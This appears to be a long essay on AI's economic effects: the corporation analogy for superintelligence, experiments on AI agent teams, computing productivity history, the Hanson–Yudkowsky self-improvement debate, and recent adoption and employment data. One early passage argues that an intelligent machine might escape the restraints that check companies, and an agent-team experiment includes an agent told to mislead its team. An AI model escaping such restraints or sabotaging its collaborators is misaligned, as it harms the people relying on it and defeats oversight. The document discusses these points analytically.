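The idea that AI is a social technology is less convincing as an argument about what AI will be able to do. A model that answers from what people have written resembles a library with a very good index, but a program can also write code, run it and try again if it fails. This is Ashby's method of producing possibilities and keeping those that pass a test, and it can find an answer that nobody has written down. Markets and laboratories are social technologies that also produce new things, so the label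 doesn't show that AI can only summarise.

### The case against the corporation

Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry in an online encyclopedia on AI alignment, argues that a company is a poor model for a machine much more intelligent than people.

A company thinks no faster than its members. AISafety.info, a website that answers questions about the risks of AI, says that no number of programmers could write an operating system in a minute. A company can train its members or hire others, but it can't change how their brains work, and its attempts to improve itself often produce more bureaucracy. A company also often plans worse than its cleverest employee. If a company the size of Microsoft had had to play the board game Go in 2010, it would have picked its best player. It would not have played much above that player's level, so it would have lost to the world champion.

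The first two points are hard to dispute. The third is weaker, and one of Arbital's own examples doesn't support it. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov played a game over the internet against "the World", more than 50,000 people who voted on each move. Kasparov won, but he was not a member of the other team, so the game cannot show that a group plays worse than its best member. The voters mostly followed the advice of Irina Krush, a fifteen-year-old who was not yet a grandmaster, and the game stayed close for a long time. The World may well have played better than any of its regular members would have alone, but one game against one of the strongest players in history can't settle the question.

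Arbital also uses these differences to dispute the argument that companies pursue profit at others' expense without destroying the world, so intelligent machines won't destroy it either. A company has to deal with rivals and governments whose members think as fast as its own. Its managers can go to prison, and its employees would refuse to help with anything that would kill them. Arbital calls ignoring these differences "reference class tennis". The objection is fair, because the argument depends on these restraints, and a machine might escape some of them.

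### Which limits come from people

To decide how much of the comparison applies to AI, it helps to ask where each limit of a company comes from. A group of AI agents would lack human members but would still have to coordinate. (An AI agent is a program in which a language model takes actions, such as searching the web or editing a file, and uses the results to decide what to do next.)

| Limit of a company | Source | Would a group of AI agents share it? |
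|---|---|---|
| Members think at human speed | People | No, though each agent still takes time |
| Nobody can redesign the members | People | Much less, since developers can retrain a model |
| New members need years of education | People | No, since developers can copy a trained model |
| Some steps have to wait for others | Coordination | Yes |
| Each member knows only part of the facts | Coordination | Yes, unless one agent can hold all of them |
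| Somebody has to check the work | Coordination | Yes |
| Members have conflicting aims | Both | Partly |

People bring some conflicting aims into an organisation, and the organisation creates others. An executive may protect her career at the company's expense, which a program without a career won't do. But a sales department rewarded for orders will still clash with a factory rewarded for low costs, whether people or programs do the work. AI agents with different instructions could clash in the same way.

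### Experiments with teams of AI agents

Researchers have begun to test the lower half of that table. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) gave twenty small programming jobs to teams of one to five copies of the same model. Eighteen of the jobs were independent in one version, while sixteen depended on one another in a second. By the bottleneck formula, five agents can be at most 3.6 times as fast as one in the first version, where 90% of the work can run in parallel, and at most 1.2 times as fast in the second, where only 20% can.

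The teams broadly followed this pattern, and most of them gained less than the formula allows. When the researchers assigned the jobs in advance, the median team was 1.36 times as fast as a single agent. When the agents divided the jobs among themselves, the median team was slower than a single agent, at 0.88 times the speed. Agents edited the same file at once, overwrote one another's work and started jobs before the earlier jobs they depended on were ready. They also sent more messages as the teams grew. However, agents that divided the work themselves spent less time waiting for a slow teammate.

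*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) found similar results when it compared single agents with four kinds of team, using the same total computing budget for each, in 260 combinations of model, team and task. On financial analysis, teams with a coordinator scored 81% higher than single agents, because several agents could search company filings and news at the same time. On planning tasks in Minecraft, every kind of team scored 39 to 70% lower than single agents. A single agent could build a wall in three steps by looking up the recipe, moving the stone and crafting the wall, whereas a team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check supplies that every agent could already see.

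AI agents find divided knowledge as difficult as people do. On the same three tasks that Li and colleagues gave to human groups, agents using the model GPT-4.1 chose correctly 73% of the time when they had all the facts. When the facts were divided among them, they chose correctly 23% of the time after discussion. Across 65 such tasks and fifteen models, a single agent with all the facts averaged 81%, while groups with the facts divided averaged 30%. Larger groups gained less from discussion, which added 35 percentage points in groups of three and less than one point in groups of seven, though only a few tasks used the larger groups.

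The agents could combine the facts well enough once they had them. When Li and colleagues made every agent state everything it knew at the start, the accuracy of GPT-4.1's groups rose from 4% to 93% on a set of eighteen tasks. Accuracy rose to 80% under a milder rule, which required each agent to share one or two relevant facts and give a reason why the leading choice might be wrong before the group could vote. Good meeting procedures may therefore matter as much for AI agents as management practices did for the mills near Mumbai.

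Agents also struggled to keep agreements. In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked pairs of agents to add two features to the same program, each working on its own copy. The agents could message each other but not see each other's files. With the leading models tested, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, pairs succeeded in about a quarter of the tasks, roughly half as often as one agent that built both features. Messages reduced clashing edits but did not raise the success rate.

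Khatua and colleagues examined fifty failures to find their causes. In 42% of them, one agent had explained its plan but the other acted as if it hadn't been told. In 32%, an agent did not do what it had promised. The agents had the same overall goal and no careers to protect, so conflicting aims cannot explain the failures. Coordination was harder than in most offices, because neither agent could check the other's promises by looking at its work. Human programmers did not take the test, so it can't show whether they would have done better.

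Arbital's complaint that companies plan worse than their best member also applies to AI teams. Pappu and colleagues gave teams of four agents a survival puzzle, which involves ranking fifteen items by their usefulness after a crash on the Moon. They gave one agent the correct answers and told the other three who the expert was. The team's ranking still had about 80% more error than the expert's. The other agents treated the expert's view as one opinion among several and proposed compromises, and larger teams diluted it further. Compromising also protected teams from sabotage, because it diluted the suggestions of an agent told to mislead them.

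Those teams used small, older models. Pappu and colleagues also tested teams of newer models on exam questions, and reported that the teams fell 6 to 41% short of whichever member was best on each question, which nobody knows beforehand. The teams also scored below the best single model overall on all five sets of questions, but usually by only a few points. When the researchers told the teams which model was likely to be strongest on a question, the teams beat the best single model on four of the five sets.

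Checking helped contain mistakes. Kim and colleagues estimated from their logs that errors increased the work by a factor of about 17 when agents worked separately and nobody compared their results, and by a factor of about 4 when a coordinating agent checked the results. Final results differed much less, with teams failing around 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents. Checking also took effort, as it does in a company.

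All of these experiments used models from early 2026 or before, and later models may well keep their promises better. The limit on work whose steps depend on one another will remain, because it follows from arithmetic. How much the other limits matter depends on how often a task needs more than one agent. Companies employ many people partly because one person has limited time and can learn only so much. An agent that can work quickly in many fields needs less help from other agents. Kim and colleagues found that adding agents tended to do harm once a single agent could solve about 45% of the tasks. As models improve, some coordination may become unnecessary because one agent does the work that a department used to share, though any manager who has to approve that work will still be a bottleneck.

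## Computers and software before generative AI

An AI agent is a computer program, so its closest precedent is earlier software. Firms have used electronic computers since the 1950s, giving economists decades of data on their price, adoption and effect on output.

### The falling cost of computation

*Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) compares calculation by hand with the performance of 253 machines, the latest from 2006. Its unit of computing power is roughly the speed of a person who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in eighty. Early machines were only modestly better than hand calculation. In 1909 the Burroughs Adding Machine Company reported that its machine let a clerk add a column of figures in a sixth of the usual time. Before the Second World War, the best machines were ten to a hundred times as fast as a person.

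Progress in computing sped up abruptly around 1945, when engineers were developing electronic computers. For the next sixty years, the computing power a dollar could buy doubled about every eighteen months. A million computations take a person 278 hours by hand. Doing them on a typical machine of the 1960s cost as much as ten seconds of a worker's time, and by 2000–06 the cost had fallen to that of thirty billionths of a second.

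Electricity became about twenty times cheaper relative to wages in the half-century after its introduction. At the pace Nordhaus measured after the Second World War, computing became about 16 billion times cheaper in the same length of time. His data for the early machines are rough, and he measured only speed on test problems, but even if his figure is a hundred times too high, computing still became about 160 million times cheaper.

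### Solow's remark

The economist Robert Solow wrote in *We'd Better Watch Out* (1987), a newspaper review of a book about American manufacturing, that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Economists called this lack of a visible productivity gain the Solow paradox and proposed many explanations. *The Solow Productivity Paradox* (Triplett, 1999) reviewed the most common ones, beginning with the possibility that computers were not everywhere, because they made up only a small share of the country's capital and output.

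Oliner and Sichel (1994), in *Computers and Output Growth Revisited*, estimated how much computers added to output growth by multiplying their share of income by the growth of their stock, as Crafts did for steam. From 1970 to 1992 the stock of computers, adjusted for quality, grew by about 28% a year but added only 0.16 of a percentage point a year to output growth, because computers earned a small share of income. These figures imply a share of roughly 0.6%. Even in 1993 computers made up only 2% of the value of business equipment and buildings.

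The contribution stayed small even when Oliner and Sichel assumed that computers earned unusually high returns or produced a lot of output that statisticians missed. Counting software and the staff who ran the machines roughly doubled the contribution. Looking back a few years later, they wrote that expectations had been unrealistic and that there had been no puzzle.

### Why a vast fall in price had a modest effect

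The cost-share rule explains most of this. Nordhaus reports that computers, software and office equipment made up 0.1% of all capital in 1945 and 2.3% in 2000. The same yearly improvement in computing therefore mattered about twenty times as much to the economy in 2000 as in 1945.

Processors got cheaper faster than the other parts of a computer, but they made up only part of its price. In late 2005 one Intel processor cost $218, and the Dell computer that contained it cost $809. The rest of the price covered the hard drive, the case, assembly and so on. A firm also had to pay for programs and for someone to use the computer.

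As computing became cheaper, people also used it for less valuable things. A company that could afford an hour of computing a month in 1955 might have used it to work out the payroll. Fifty years later, a clerk's computer sat idle between keystrokes for much of the day. Nordhaus thinks the value of an extra computation probably fell about as fast as its cost.

Computers also left much of the work as slow as before. A bank's program can calculate the payments on a mortgage in a second, but somebody still has to value the house and decide whether to lend. A faster computer would therefore save the bank almost no time, as the bottleneck formula predicts. The bank might gain more by rearranging the other steps, but learning how takes time, as it did with electric motors.

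### The boom of 1995 to 2004

In 1994 Oliner and Sichel also predicted that buying more computers and software would probably not speed up growth much by itself, because the two would remain a small share of capital. But from 1995 American productivity grew much faster. Oliner and Sichel later reported that price-adjusted spending on computers had more than quadrupled since 1995. *Information Technology and the U.S. Productivity Revival* describes an emerging consensus that both making and using information technology had contributed substantially to the boom.

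It lasted about nine years. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2013), in *Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?*, found that output per hour grew by just over 1.5% a year from 2004 to 2012, about as slowly as it had from 1974 to 1995. Information technology still contributed 0.64 of a percentage point a year, but this was slightly less than before the boom. Their estimates help to explain the rise and the fall:

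| | 1974–95 | 1996–2004 | 2005–12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of income earned by computers, software and communications equipment | 3.3% | 5.9% | 6.4% |
| Yearly fall in the price of computers relative to other goods | 19% | 23% | 15% |
| Yearly growth of total factor productivity in the rest of business | 0.14% | 0.94% | 0.06% |

The share of income nearly doubled, which is one reason growth picked up more than Oliner and Sichel had expected. Their arithmetic explained the past well, but their forecast depended on the share staying small. A forecaster who applies the cost-share rule to AI's present share of costs could make the same mistake. After 2004 the share remained high, but computers got cheaper more slowly, and companies moved much of their production abroad.

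The largest change was in the businesses that did not make information technology, and these produced about 95% of output. The acceleration there added about three-quarters of a percentage point a year to productivity growth, which raised the level of productivity by some 7% over nine years. This may have been the delayed benefit of reorganising shops, warehouses and offices around computers. If so, growth accounting understates the contribution of computers. But total factor productivity also includes improvements unrelated to computers. The acceleration had ended by 2005, as one would expect of a one-off rise in the level of productivity.

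Byrne and colleagues thought the information technology revolution was still under way, because chips were improving quickly and electricity had brought a second surge in productivity after a pause. They projected that output per hour would grow by about 1.8% a year, or 2.5% if faster progress in information technology led to more innovation elsewhere. Even the optimistic projection was only slightly above the average since 1889, which was 2.25%.

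### A test of copying and speed

Ordinary software already cost almost nothing to copy and could work far faster than a person, two properties that people can point to when they argue that AI is different in kind from an engine. Once a company had written a spreadsheet program, another copy cost the price of a disk, and later less than that. A typical computer of 2000–06 did as many computations in one second as Nordhaus's human calculator could do in about 26,000 years.

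Long-run growth did not rise. Output per hour grew faster for nine years, then more slowly than its average since 1889. A technology can therefore be cheap to copy and very fast and still affect growth as earlier inventions did, by raising it only for a while.

Software may still have achieved a lot, because growth might have been even lower without it if the gains from older inventions were running out. Copying and speed could also matter much more when combined with a third property that ordinary software lacked.

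One possible difference in kind between generative AI and earlier software is the ability to do tasks that nobody can write down as rules. A firm could copy its payroll program a million times, but none of the copies could answer an unusual complaint from a customer. Copying and fast calculation sped up one part of the work, and people did the rest at their old speed. The ability to work without written rules meets the standard for a difference in kind because it is a specific property that would break a specific relation. If programs no longer need written rules, people's time may no longer limit how much a firm can produce.

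People are often unaware of the rules they follow, as Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the theory of AI, discusses in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), a collection of blog posts and other writing. A person can easily imagine an apple upside down but can't observe how her brain does it. Early AI researchers noticed the words and symbols that people use when they think but missed most of the mental work behind them, so they underestimated how hard thinking would be to program.

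The reply explains well why software left so many jobs to people, but not all earlier software depended on written rules for its task. Spam filters and programs that read handwriting learned from examples long before generative AI, though they were too narrow to change the general picture. Slow reorganisation could also explain the modest gains, and we can't tell the two explanations apart from the growth figures. And a program that needs no written rules may still have to wait for an experiment, a delivery or a customer's decision. AI could therefore have larger effects than ordinary software did, but how much larger depends on how much of the work that software left to people it can do.

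### Could one company have outrun the rest?

Even if computers did not speed up growth in the whole economy, one company might have used them to build better computers and pulled ahead of everyone else. The economist Robin Hanson considered this possibility in "Fund UberTool?", a November 2008 blog post. He imagined a company, UberTool, with a set of tools that help to improve one another. It plans to reserve the improved tools for its own toolmakers until its costs are low enough to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance. He wrote that tools often help to improve other tools, but such bursts of improvement usually run out quickly, and no more than three in history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

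The next day, in "Engelbart as UberTool?", he gave the real example of Douglas Engelbart, an American computer pioneer. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to make people better at solving problems, including the problem of designing better computer tools. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco a working system with a mouse, linked documents, email and video conferencing. Engelbart was one of the few people who understood the possibilities of computers so early, and he had a skilled team. Yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up.

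Hanson observed that Engelbart's tools had not made his team radically more productive, even at improving the tools themselves. He thought that a tool needs thousands of small improvements as well as a few big ideas, and that these usually come from a large community of makers and users. He believed that even visiting the future and seeing modern software would not have helped Engelbart much. He asked why anyone should expect a small group with advanced AI to do better.

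Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools left the human brain unchanged, and most of the work was still thinking. If Engelbart had expected easier editing to make a writer 20% more productive, but had overestimated tenfold how much of the effort of writing goes into struggling with a typewriter, the real gain would have been 2%. The writer could move paragraphs around faster, but she would need just as long to think of a good argument. Yudkowsky contrasted this with an imaginary mouse that raises its user's IQ by one point with every click, which would soon make its users much better at designing mice.

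He expressed the difference with a number *k*, the amount of further improvement that each unit of improvement produces. The gains fade out if *k* is below 1, as they did for engines that help to make engines, but not if *k* is 1 or more. Suppose an optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, makes itself 20% faster. If *k* is 0.2, each further gain is a fifth of the one before, so the total rises from 20% to 24%, then to 24.8%, and never passes 25%.

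A program can revise its own methods and still have a low *k*. In the 1980s Douglas Lenat wrote EURISKO, which changed its own rules of thumb and its rules for changing them. It became champion of the war game Traveller without having played a person before. But its changes led to too few further changes, and it stalled even with Lenat's help.

A small company also gets most of its progress from outside. If it makes 1% of the improvements it uses, working 50% faster speeds up its overall progress by only 0.5%. Engelbart could have written better software, but he would still have had to buy hardware and electricity from others.

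Hanson objected that computers had surely raised office workers' productivity by more than the 10% Yudkowsky had suggested. Yudkowsky replied that most office work does not produce better tools, so making it more productive does not lead to further gains. The distinction is sound, but his percentages are guesses, and he based his account of Engelbart's thinking on part of a single paper.

Engelbart's failure fits both explanations, but they have different implications for a company whose AI can do the thinking as well as the typing. On Yudkowsky's account, *k* could be much higher for that company. On Hanson's, the company would still need thousands of small improvements that other people make.

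The history of computing provides a partial test, because engineers have long used computers to design better ones. If this loop were strong enough, progress should have kept speeding up. By Nordhaus's estimates, the price of computing power fell by about 36% a year from 1945 to 1955, 19% a year from 1975 to 1985, 52% a year over the following decade, and 46% a year after that. Progress was always fast, but it sometimes slowed. Yudkowsky himself notes that no company or country gained a lasting lead. But human engineers were part of the loop throughout, so the record can't show what would happen if software replaced them.

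### Chess, from aid to rival to partner

In chess, software eventually took over the whole task, and players' ratings show each stage. In the Elo rating system, a player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect to score about 76% of the points in a match, and one rated 400 above can expect about 91%. A strong club player is rated around 2,000 and a world champion around 2,800.

Chess players used computers to prepare for games before computers could beat the best players. In 1987 Garry Kasparov, then world champion, began to prepare for opponents with ChessBase, a database of past games. Programs could already beat most amateurs, and Belle, a machine built at Bell Laboratories, had reached master level in 1983, with an American rating of about 2,250. In 1988 Deep Thought beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen. Kasparov defeated its successor, IBM's Deep Blue, in 1996, but in May 1997 he lost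 to an improved version by 3½ points to 2½.

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue searched up to 200 million positions a second and scored them with a formula. Its engineers had not written down how Kasparov thinks, and he could not have fully explained it to them. Software can therefore take over a task even when nobody can describe how people do it, as long as programmers find another method that works. This is another reason to be cautious about the claim that ordinary software was limited to tasks people could put into rules.

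For some years after Deep Blue's victory, a person and a program together could still play better than the program alone. In 1998 Kasparov and Veselin Topalov played a match in León, Spain, in which both could consult a computer. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess a month earlier, but this match ended 3–3. In 2005 two American amateurs, rated about 1,700 and 1,400, won an online tournament open to any combination of people and programs. They beat teams that included grandmasters, largely because they were skilled at using several computers to check a position.

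A partner makes a program stronger only if she corrects more mistakes than she adds. Suppose, using invented figures, that a program makes ten bad moves in every hundred. Its partner corrects four of them but replaces two good moves with bad ones, so the pair makes eight. Later the program improves and makes only one bad move in a hundred. If the partner still corrects 40% of its mistakes and still spoils two good moves, the pair makes 2.6 bad moves on average, and the program would do better alone.

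Chess programs kept improving. In 2006 Deep Fritz beat the world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, 4–2. In 2014 Magnus Carlsen reached 2,882, the highest rating of any human player. The best programs now have ratings of about 3,600, although these come from separate lists based mostly on games between programs. By the late 2010s a human partner added little or nothing to a leading program in ordinary play. Human partners therefore remained useful for at most about twenty years after Deep Blue's victory, though no single match marks the end of that period.

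Those twenty years in chess are a poor basis for predicting other work. Playing chess consists only of choosing moves, so no other step can hold the program back, and every game ends with a clear result. A doctor may no longer be able to improve a program's diagnoses but still have to examine the patient, explain the treatment and take responsibility for it.

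## Generative AI measured against the earlier technologies

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so most people have had access to generative AI for less than four years. At the same age, Watt's engine and the electric motor had hardly changed output, so it is too early to judge how large AI's effect will become. But economists can already compare how fast people have adopted it, how much more they produce with it, and who has had more trouble finding work.

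### Use by people

Americans have taken up generative AI faster than they took up the personal computer or the internet. The share of adults aged 18 to 64 who use it for any purpose rose from 44.6% in the third quarter of 2024 to 61.8% in the second quarter of 2026 (Bick, Blandin and Deming, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, 2026). The share of employed people who use it in their jobs rose from 33.3% to 45.2% (Bick, Blandin and Deming, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, 2026).

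Economists compare how quickly technologies spread by counting years from each one's first mass-market product. By that count, nearly 40% of people used generative AI after two years, according to the St. Louis Fed's *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*. The internet took about five years to reach a similar share and the personal computer about twelve. After twenty years, 75% of people used the internet and 66% used personal computers. Generative AI has nearly reached that 66% after three and a half years.

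Part of this lead comes from the personal computer and the internet, which were already widespread, just as the electric motor would have spread faster if every factory had already had wiring. A family in the 1980s had to buy a computer and learn to operate it, while people who wanted to try ChatGPT could open a web page on a device they already owned. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, give this existing infrastructure as one reason for AI's rapid spread, along with the fact that people can use it by typing or speaking, without training.

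These figures count everyone who uses AI, however little. In November 2025, 41% of American workers used generative AI in their jobs, but only 12% had used it every day of the previous week. Google, which can see how people use its own AI products, reports that in the typical occupation with any AI use, people use it for only 21% of the tasks. Devine's figures for the electric motor instead give the share of all factory power that motors supplied. That share was below 5% in 1899, although many more than 5% of factories may have had a motor somewhere. The figure of 61.8% is like a count of factories with at least one motor, so it makes AI look further advanced than Devine's measure would.

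Survey results on use at work also conflict. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* lists two surveys in which use was still rising towards 50% and a third in which it had fallen.

### Use by firms

The share of firms that say they use AI is much smaller than the share of people who do. In a US Census Bureau survey, 18% of firms used AI in some part of their business between November 2025 and January 2026, and firms' plans implied a rise to 22% within six months, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026). The share stayed between 17% and 20% from December to early May, according to the Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The 9% that Baily and colleagues cited for 2025 came from an older question, which asked only about using AI to produce goods or services. In November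 2025 the Bureau began to ask about any business function, and the share of manufacturers answering yes more than doubled, so the apparent doubling from 9% to 18% among all firms is mostly due to the change in the question.

The share of firms that use AI differs from the share of workers who do, partly because most firms are small and most people work for large ones. Suppose a town has 95 firms with five workers each and five firms with 200 each. Ten of the small firms and four of the large ones use AI. Those 14 firms make up 14% of the total but employ 850 of the town's 1,475 workers, or 58%. If half of those 850 use AI themselves, 29% of the town's workers use it.

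*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that at the end of 2025, 18% of firms used AI, 41% of workers used generative AI in their jobs, and 78% of workers had an employer that used AI. The last figure comes from a survey of business executives. Firms with at least 250 employees use AI most, and they make up only 0.9% of American firms but employ 56% of workers. This helps explain why the share of workers whose employer uses AI is so much higher than the share of firms that use it.

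Allen thinks these differences in size are probably the main reason for the gap. But when *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* weights the Census answers by number of employees, the share rises only from 18% to 32%, so the other 46 percentage points must have other causes. Executives may say yes if one department has tried AI, and some may feel pressure to look up to date. People who answer the Census survey may think it asks only about serious use.

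If 41% of workers use AI while only 32% have an employer that reports using it, some workers must be using it in firms that say they do not. A clerk at such a firm may save ten minutes by asking a chatbot to improve a letter, but the firm has not reorganised its work around AI as factories did around the motor.

### A company that set out to double its output

Programmers were among the first to use generative AI heavily, and their work leaves detailed records. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, and chose pull requests as the measure. Pull requests are proposed changes to a program, which a colleague normally checks before they are added.

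The company reached its target in the tenth month. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. By then, AI was writing about 90% of them.

AI may not have caused all of that rise, because the company may have changed in other ways during the same months. He and colleagues therefore compared each developer's output before and after they began to use AI, and compared that change with the change in other developers' output in the same month. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. Two stricter methods, which compare new users only with developers who had not yet started, gave increases of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. These methods treat the rapid rise of early 2026 as a change over time unrelated to AI. If AI caused that rise, they understate its effect.

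The developers do not seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the typical pull request grew from 35 to 61 changed lines. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising as they used it more, so this measure shows no dip like the one in the productivity J-curve.

The gain also varied with the age of the code. AI raised output by 44% in projects created since 2022. In older projects, output rose by 12%, which could be chance. The newer projects also use more modern technology, so their age may not be the cause. But the pattern resembles that of the electric motor, which helped owners most when they were putting up a new building.

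Code review became the bottleneck. The company's pull requests roughly tripled while the number of human reviewers grew by half, so each had twice as many to review. The company handed much of this work to AI as well. The share of pull requests that a program reviewed rose from 19% to 84%, and the share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Human reviewers also commented on fewer pull requests and approved more without comment. Developers did not have to undo changes more often than before, which is some evidence that quality held up, though this measure would miss faults that nobody has noticed yet.

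Other research on reviewing fits this account. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) describes a study in which many pull requests written by AI got no review. In another study, of 278,790 review conversations, people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for code by other people.

He and colleagues regard the company as an unusually favourable case and treat its gains as an upper limit for the industry. The company paid for AI tools without limits, and its monthly spending on the main one rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026. Spending on that tool per pull request rose more than tenfold. The number of pull requests doesn't measure the value of the extra code.

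Developers' own impressions are a poor substitute for such records. Quartz (2026) describes a trial by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI, in which developers using AI thought they had finished 20% faster but had taken 19% longer. METR later found some evidence that newer tools save time, but did not consider it reliable.

### From code to finished programs

Most software users care about finished programs, where the gains have been much smaller. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied three generations of AI coding tools, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share their work. The first generation completes a line as the developer types, the second writes and edits code with the developer, and the third works on a whole task alone. They matched each developer who began using a tool with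 a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier who had not begun using one.

A developer saves a set of changes as a *commit*, groups commits into pull requests, and eventually publishes a numbered version of the program, called a *release*. The further a stage was from the writing of code, the less it grew:

| What Demirer and colleagues counted | Output with all three kinds of tool, as a multiple of output without them |
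|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits therefore rose by 180% and releases by 30%. The bottleneck formula gives a rough idea of what this implies. Treat the writing of code as the fast part and measure its speed by commits, so that *k* = 2.8. Releases became 1.3 times as frequent, and the formula gives that result if *s* = 0.36:

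1 / (0.64 + 0.36/2.8) ≈ 1.3.

On this reading, writing code was about 36% of the work behind a release, and the other 64% did not speed up. If AI wrote all the code instantly, developers could publish at most 1/0.64, or about 1.6, times as many releases as before. If lines of code are the better measure of speed, *k* is 17.3 and *s* falls to about 0.25. The limit is then about 1.3, and developers already have nearly all of the gain that writing code faster can bring.

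Demirer and colleagues also estimated how easily developers can substitute writing for the other work. Their estimate was 0.25, on a scale where 0 means no substitution, as the formula assumes, and 1 is the Cobb–Douglas case. Allowing for that much substitution raises the first limit from about 1.6 to about 1.7.

Developers would gain far more if AI took over other stages too. If it made 80% of the work 2.8 times faster, rather than 36% of the work, releases would become about twice as frequent. The company that He and colleagues studied was moving in this direction when it handed reviews to programs.

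Developers who publish more programs also need people who want them. Demirer and colleagues counted new programs in four online stores. Since mid-2025, the number of new programs has risen sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, more mildly in Google Play, and little on SourceForge. But total use of new programs in their first three months, measured by downloads or ratings, did not rise in any of the four stores. A larger share of new programs had almost no users. The extra programs may be poor, or people may need longer to find the good ones, and the data can't separate these explanations.

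The study has important limitations. It leaves out the software that companies write for their own use, which is a large part of the industry. Some of the code written with the newest tools may also not have been released yet. And a developer might start using an AI tool just before a busy period, which would make the tool look more powerful than it is. Demirer and colleagues tested for this bias by applying the same method to coding tools without AI.

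Daniotti and colleagues (2025), in *Global diffusion and impact of generative AI*, found an even wider gap between writing and output. They trained a program to recognise AI's style in code on GitHub and estimated that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions (self-contained pieces of a program) in the United States. Yet they estimated that this had raised the amount of code people contributed by only 3.6%. Much of what AI wrote must have replaced code that people would otherwise have written. Their data are older than those of Demirer and colleagues, and the tools have improved since.

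Companies outside the software industry often have to make complementary investments before AI can help them. Appel and colleagues suggest that a business may need to collect information from many places before a model can do a complicated task well, and that for some this means expensive changes to their records and organisation.

### National productivity

The evidence for the economy as a whole is less certain. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026), in *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation*, estimate that software and research on software contributed one percentage point of the 2% annual growth in American output per hour from 2017 to 2024. Growth was 1.2 points faster than in 2012–17, and they attribute half of that acceleration to software. They conclude that AI is already materially affecting official productivity figures.

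One point a year is a lot compared with earlier technologies. Steam contributed 0.41 of a point at its peak, and all information technology 0.64 from 2004 to 2012. But Bontadini and colleagues measured software of every kind, and only the last two years of their period came after the launch of ChatGPT. Most of the contribution must have come from older software, including older kinds of AI, such as programs that recommend films or detect fraud. Even with software's contribution, output per hour grew slightly more slowly than its long-run average.

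The cost-share rule gives another idea of the possible size. Suppose that each of the 45% of workers who use generative AI in their jobs uses it for 21% of their work, and that it saves a quarter of the cost of that work. The gain in productivity is then

0.45 × 0.21 × 0.25 ≈ 2.4%.

Spread over the three and a half years since ChatGPT appeared, this is about 0.7 of a point a year, close to the contribution of information technology after 2004. The estimate is generous because Google's figure covers all the tasks for which anyone in an occupation uses AI, and few people will use it for all of them. The quarter is an assumption, and the calculation ignores bottlenecks and non-labour costs. The real gain could easily be a third as large, and then the ordinary ups and downs of the economy would hide it.

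Data centre construction also makes AI's economic effects harder to measure, because it adds to national output whether or not anybody benefits from AI. Suppose a company spends $10 billion on a data centre, including $6 billion on imported chips. The other $4 billion counts as national output in the year of construction, even if the data centre sits unused. The people who build it also work more hours, so output per hour hardly changes unless they are much more productive than the average worker.

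Once the data centre is running, its owner earns income by selling computing, and growth accounting credits this to capital. Customers benefit separately. If an insurance company uses AI to handle more claims with the same staff, its own output per hour rises. To tell whether using AI is raising productivity, forecasters should therefore look at insurers, law firms and other customers, not at the growth of total output during a building boom. Railways likewise added to output while track was being laid, before they saved farmers any money on freight.

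### Young workers in exposed jobs

Generative AI has not caused large job losses across the American economy. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses monthly records of 3.5 to 5 million workers from ADP, a payroll company. It ranks occupations by how much of their work language models could do or speed up. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4%, compared with 6% for all workers in the data.

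The number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three-fifths. The exposed occupations therefore ended up with 19% fewer young workers than if their numbers had kept pace (89 instead of 110 for every 100 at the start). By the same measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025. Older workers had no comparable gap.

Employers created the gap by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing more of them. Young workers in the most exposed jobs became less likely to leave or lose them, unlike the telephone operators, who lost jobs they already had.

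The decline was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where people mostly use it to learn, or to check or improve their own work. Appel and colleagues found in 2025 that when businesses connected Claude directly to their own software, 77% of use was automation, meaning that Claude did the task for them, compared with about half among people who chatted with Claude themselves.

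Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is good at what people learn from books and courses, which is most of what a new graduate has to offer. Experienced workers also know things that nobody has written down, such as how to handle a particular client. This would explain the difference between age groups. But they describe their findings as early indicators and do not claim that AI caused the difference, because several other explanations are possible.

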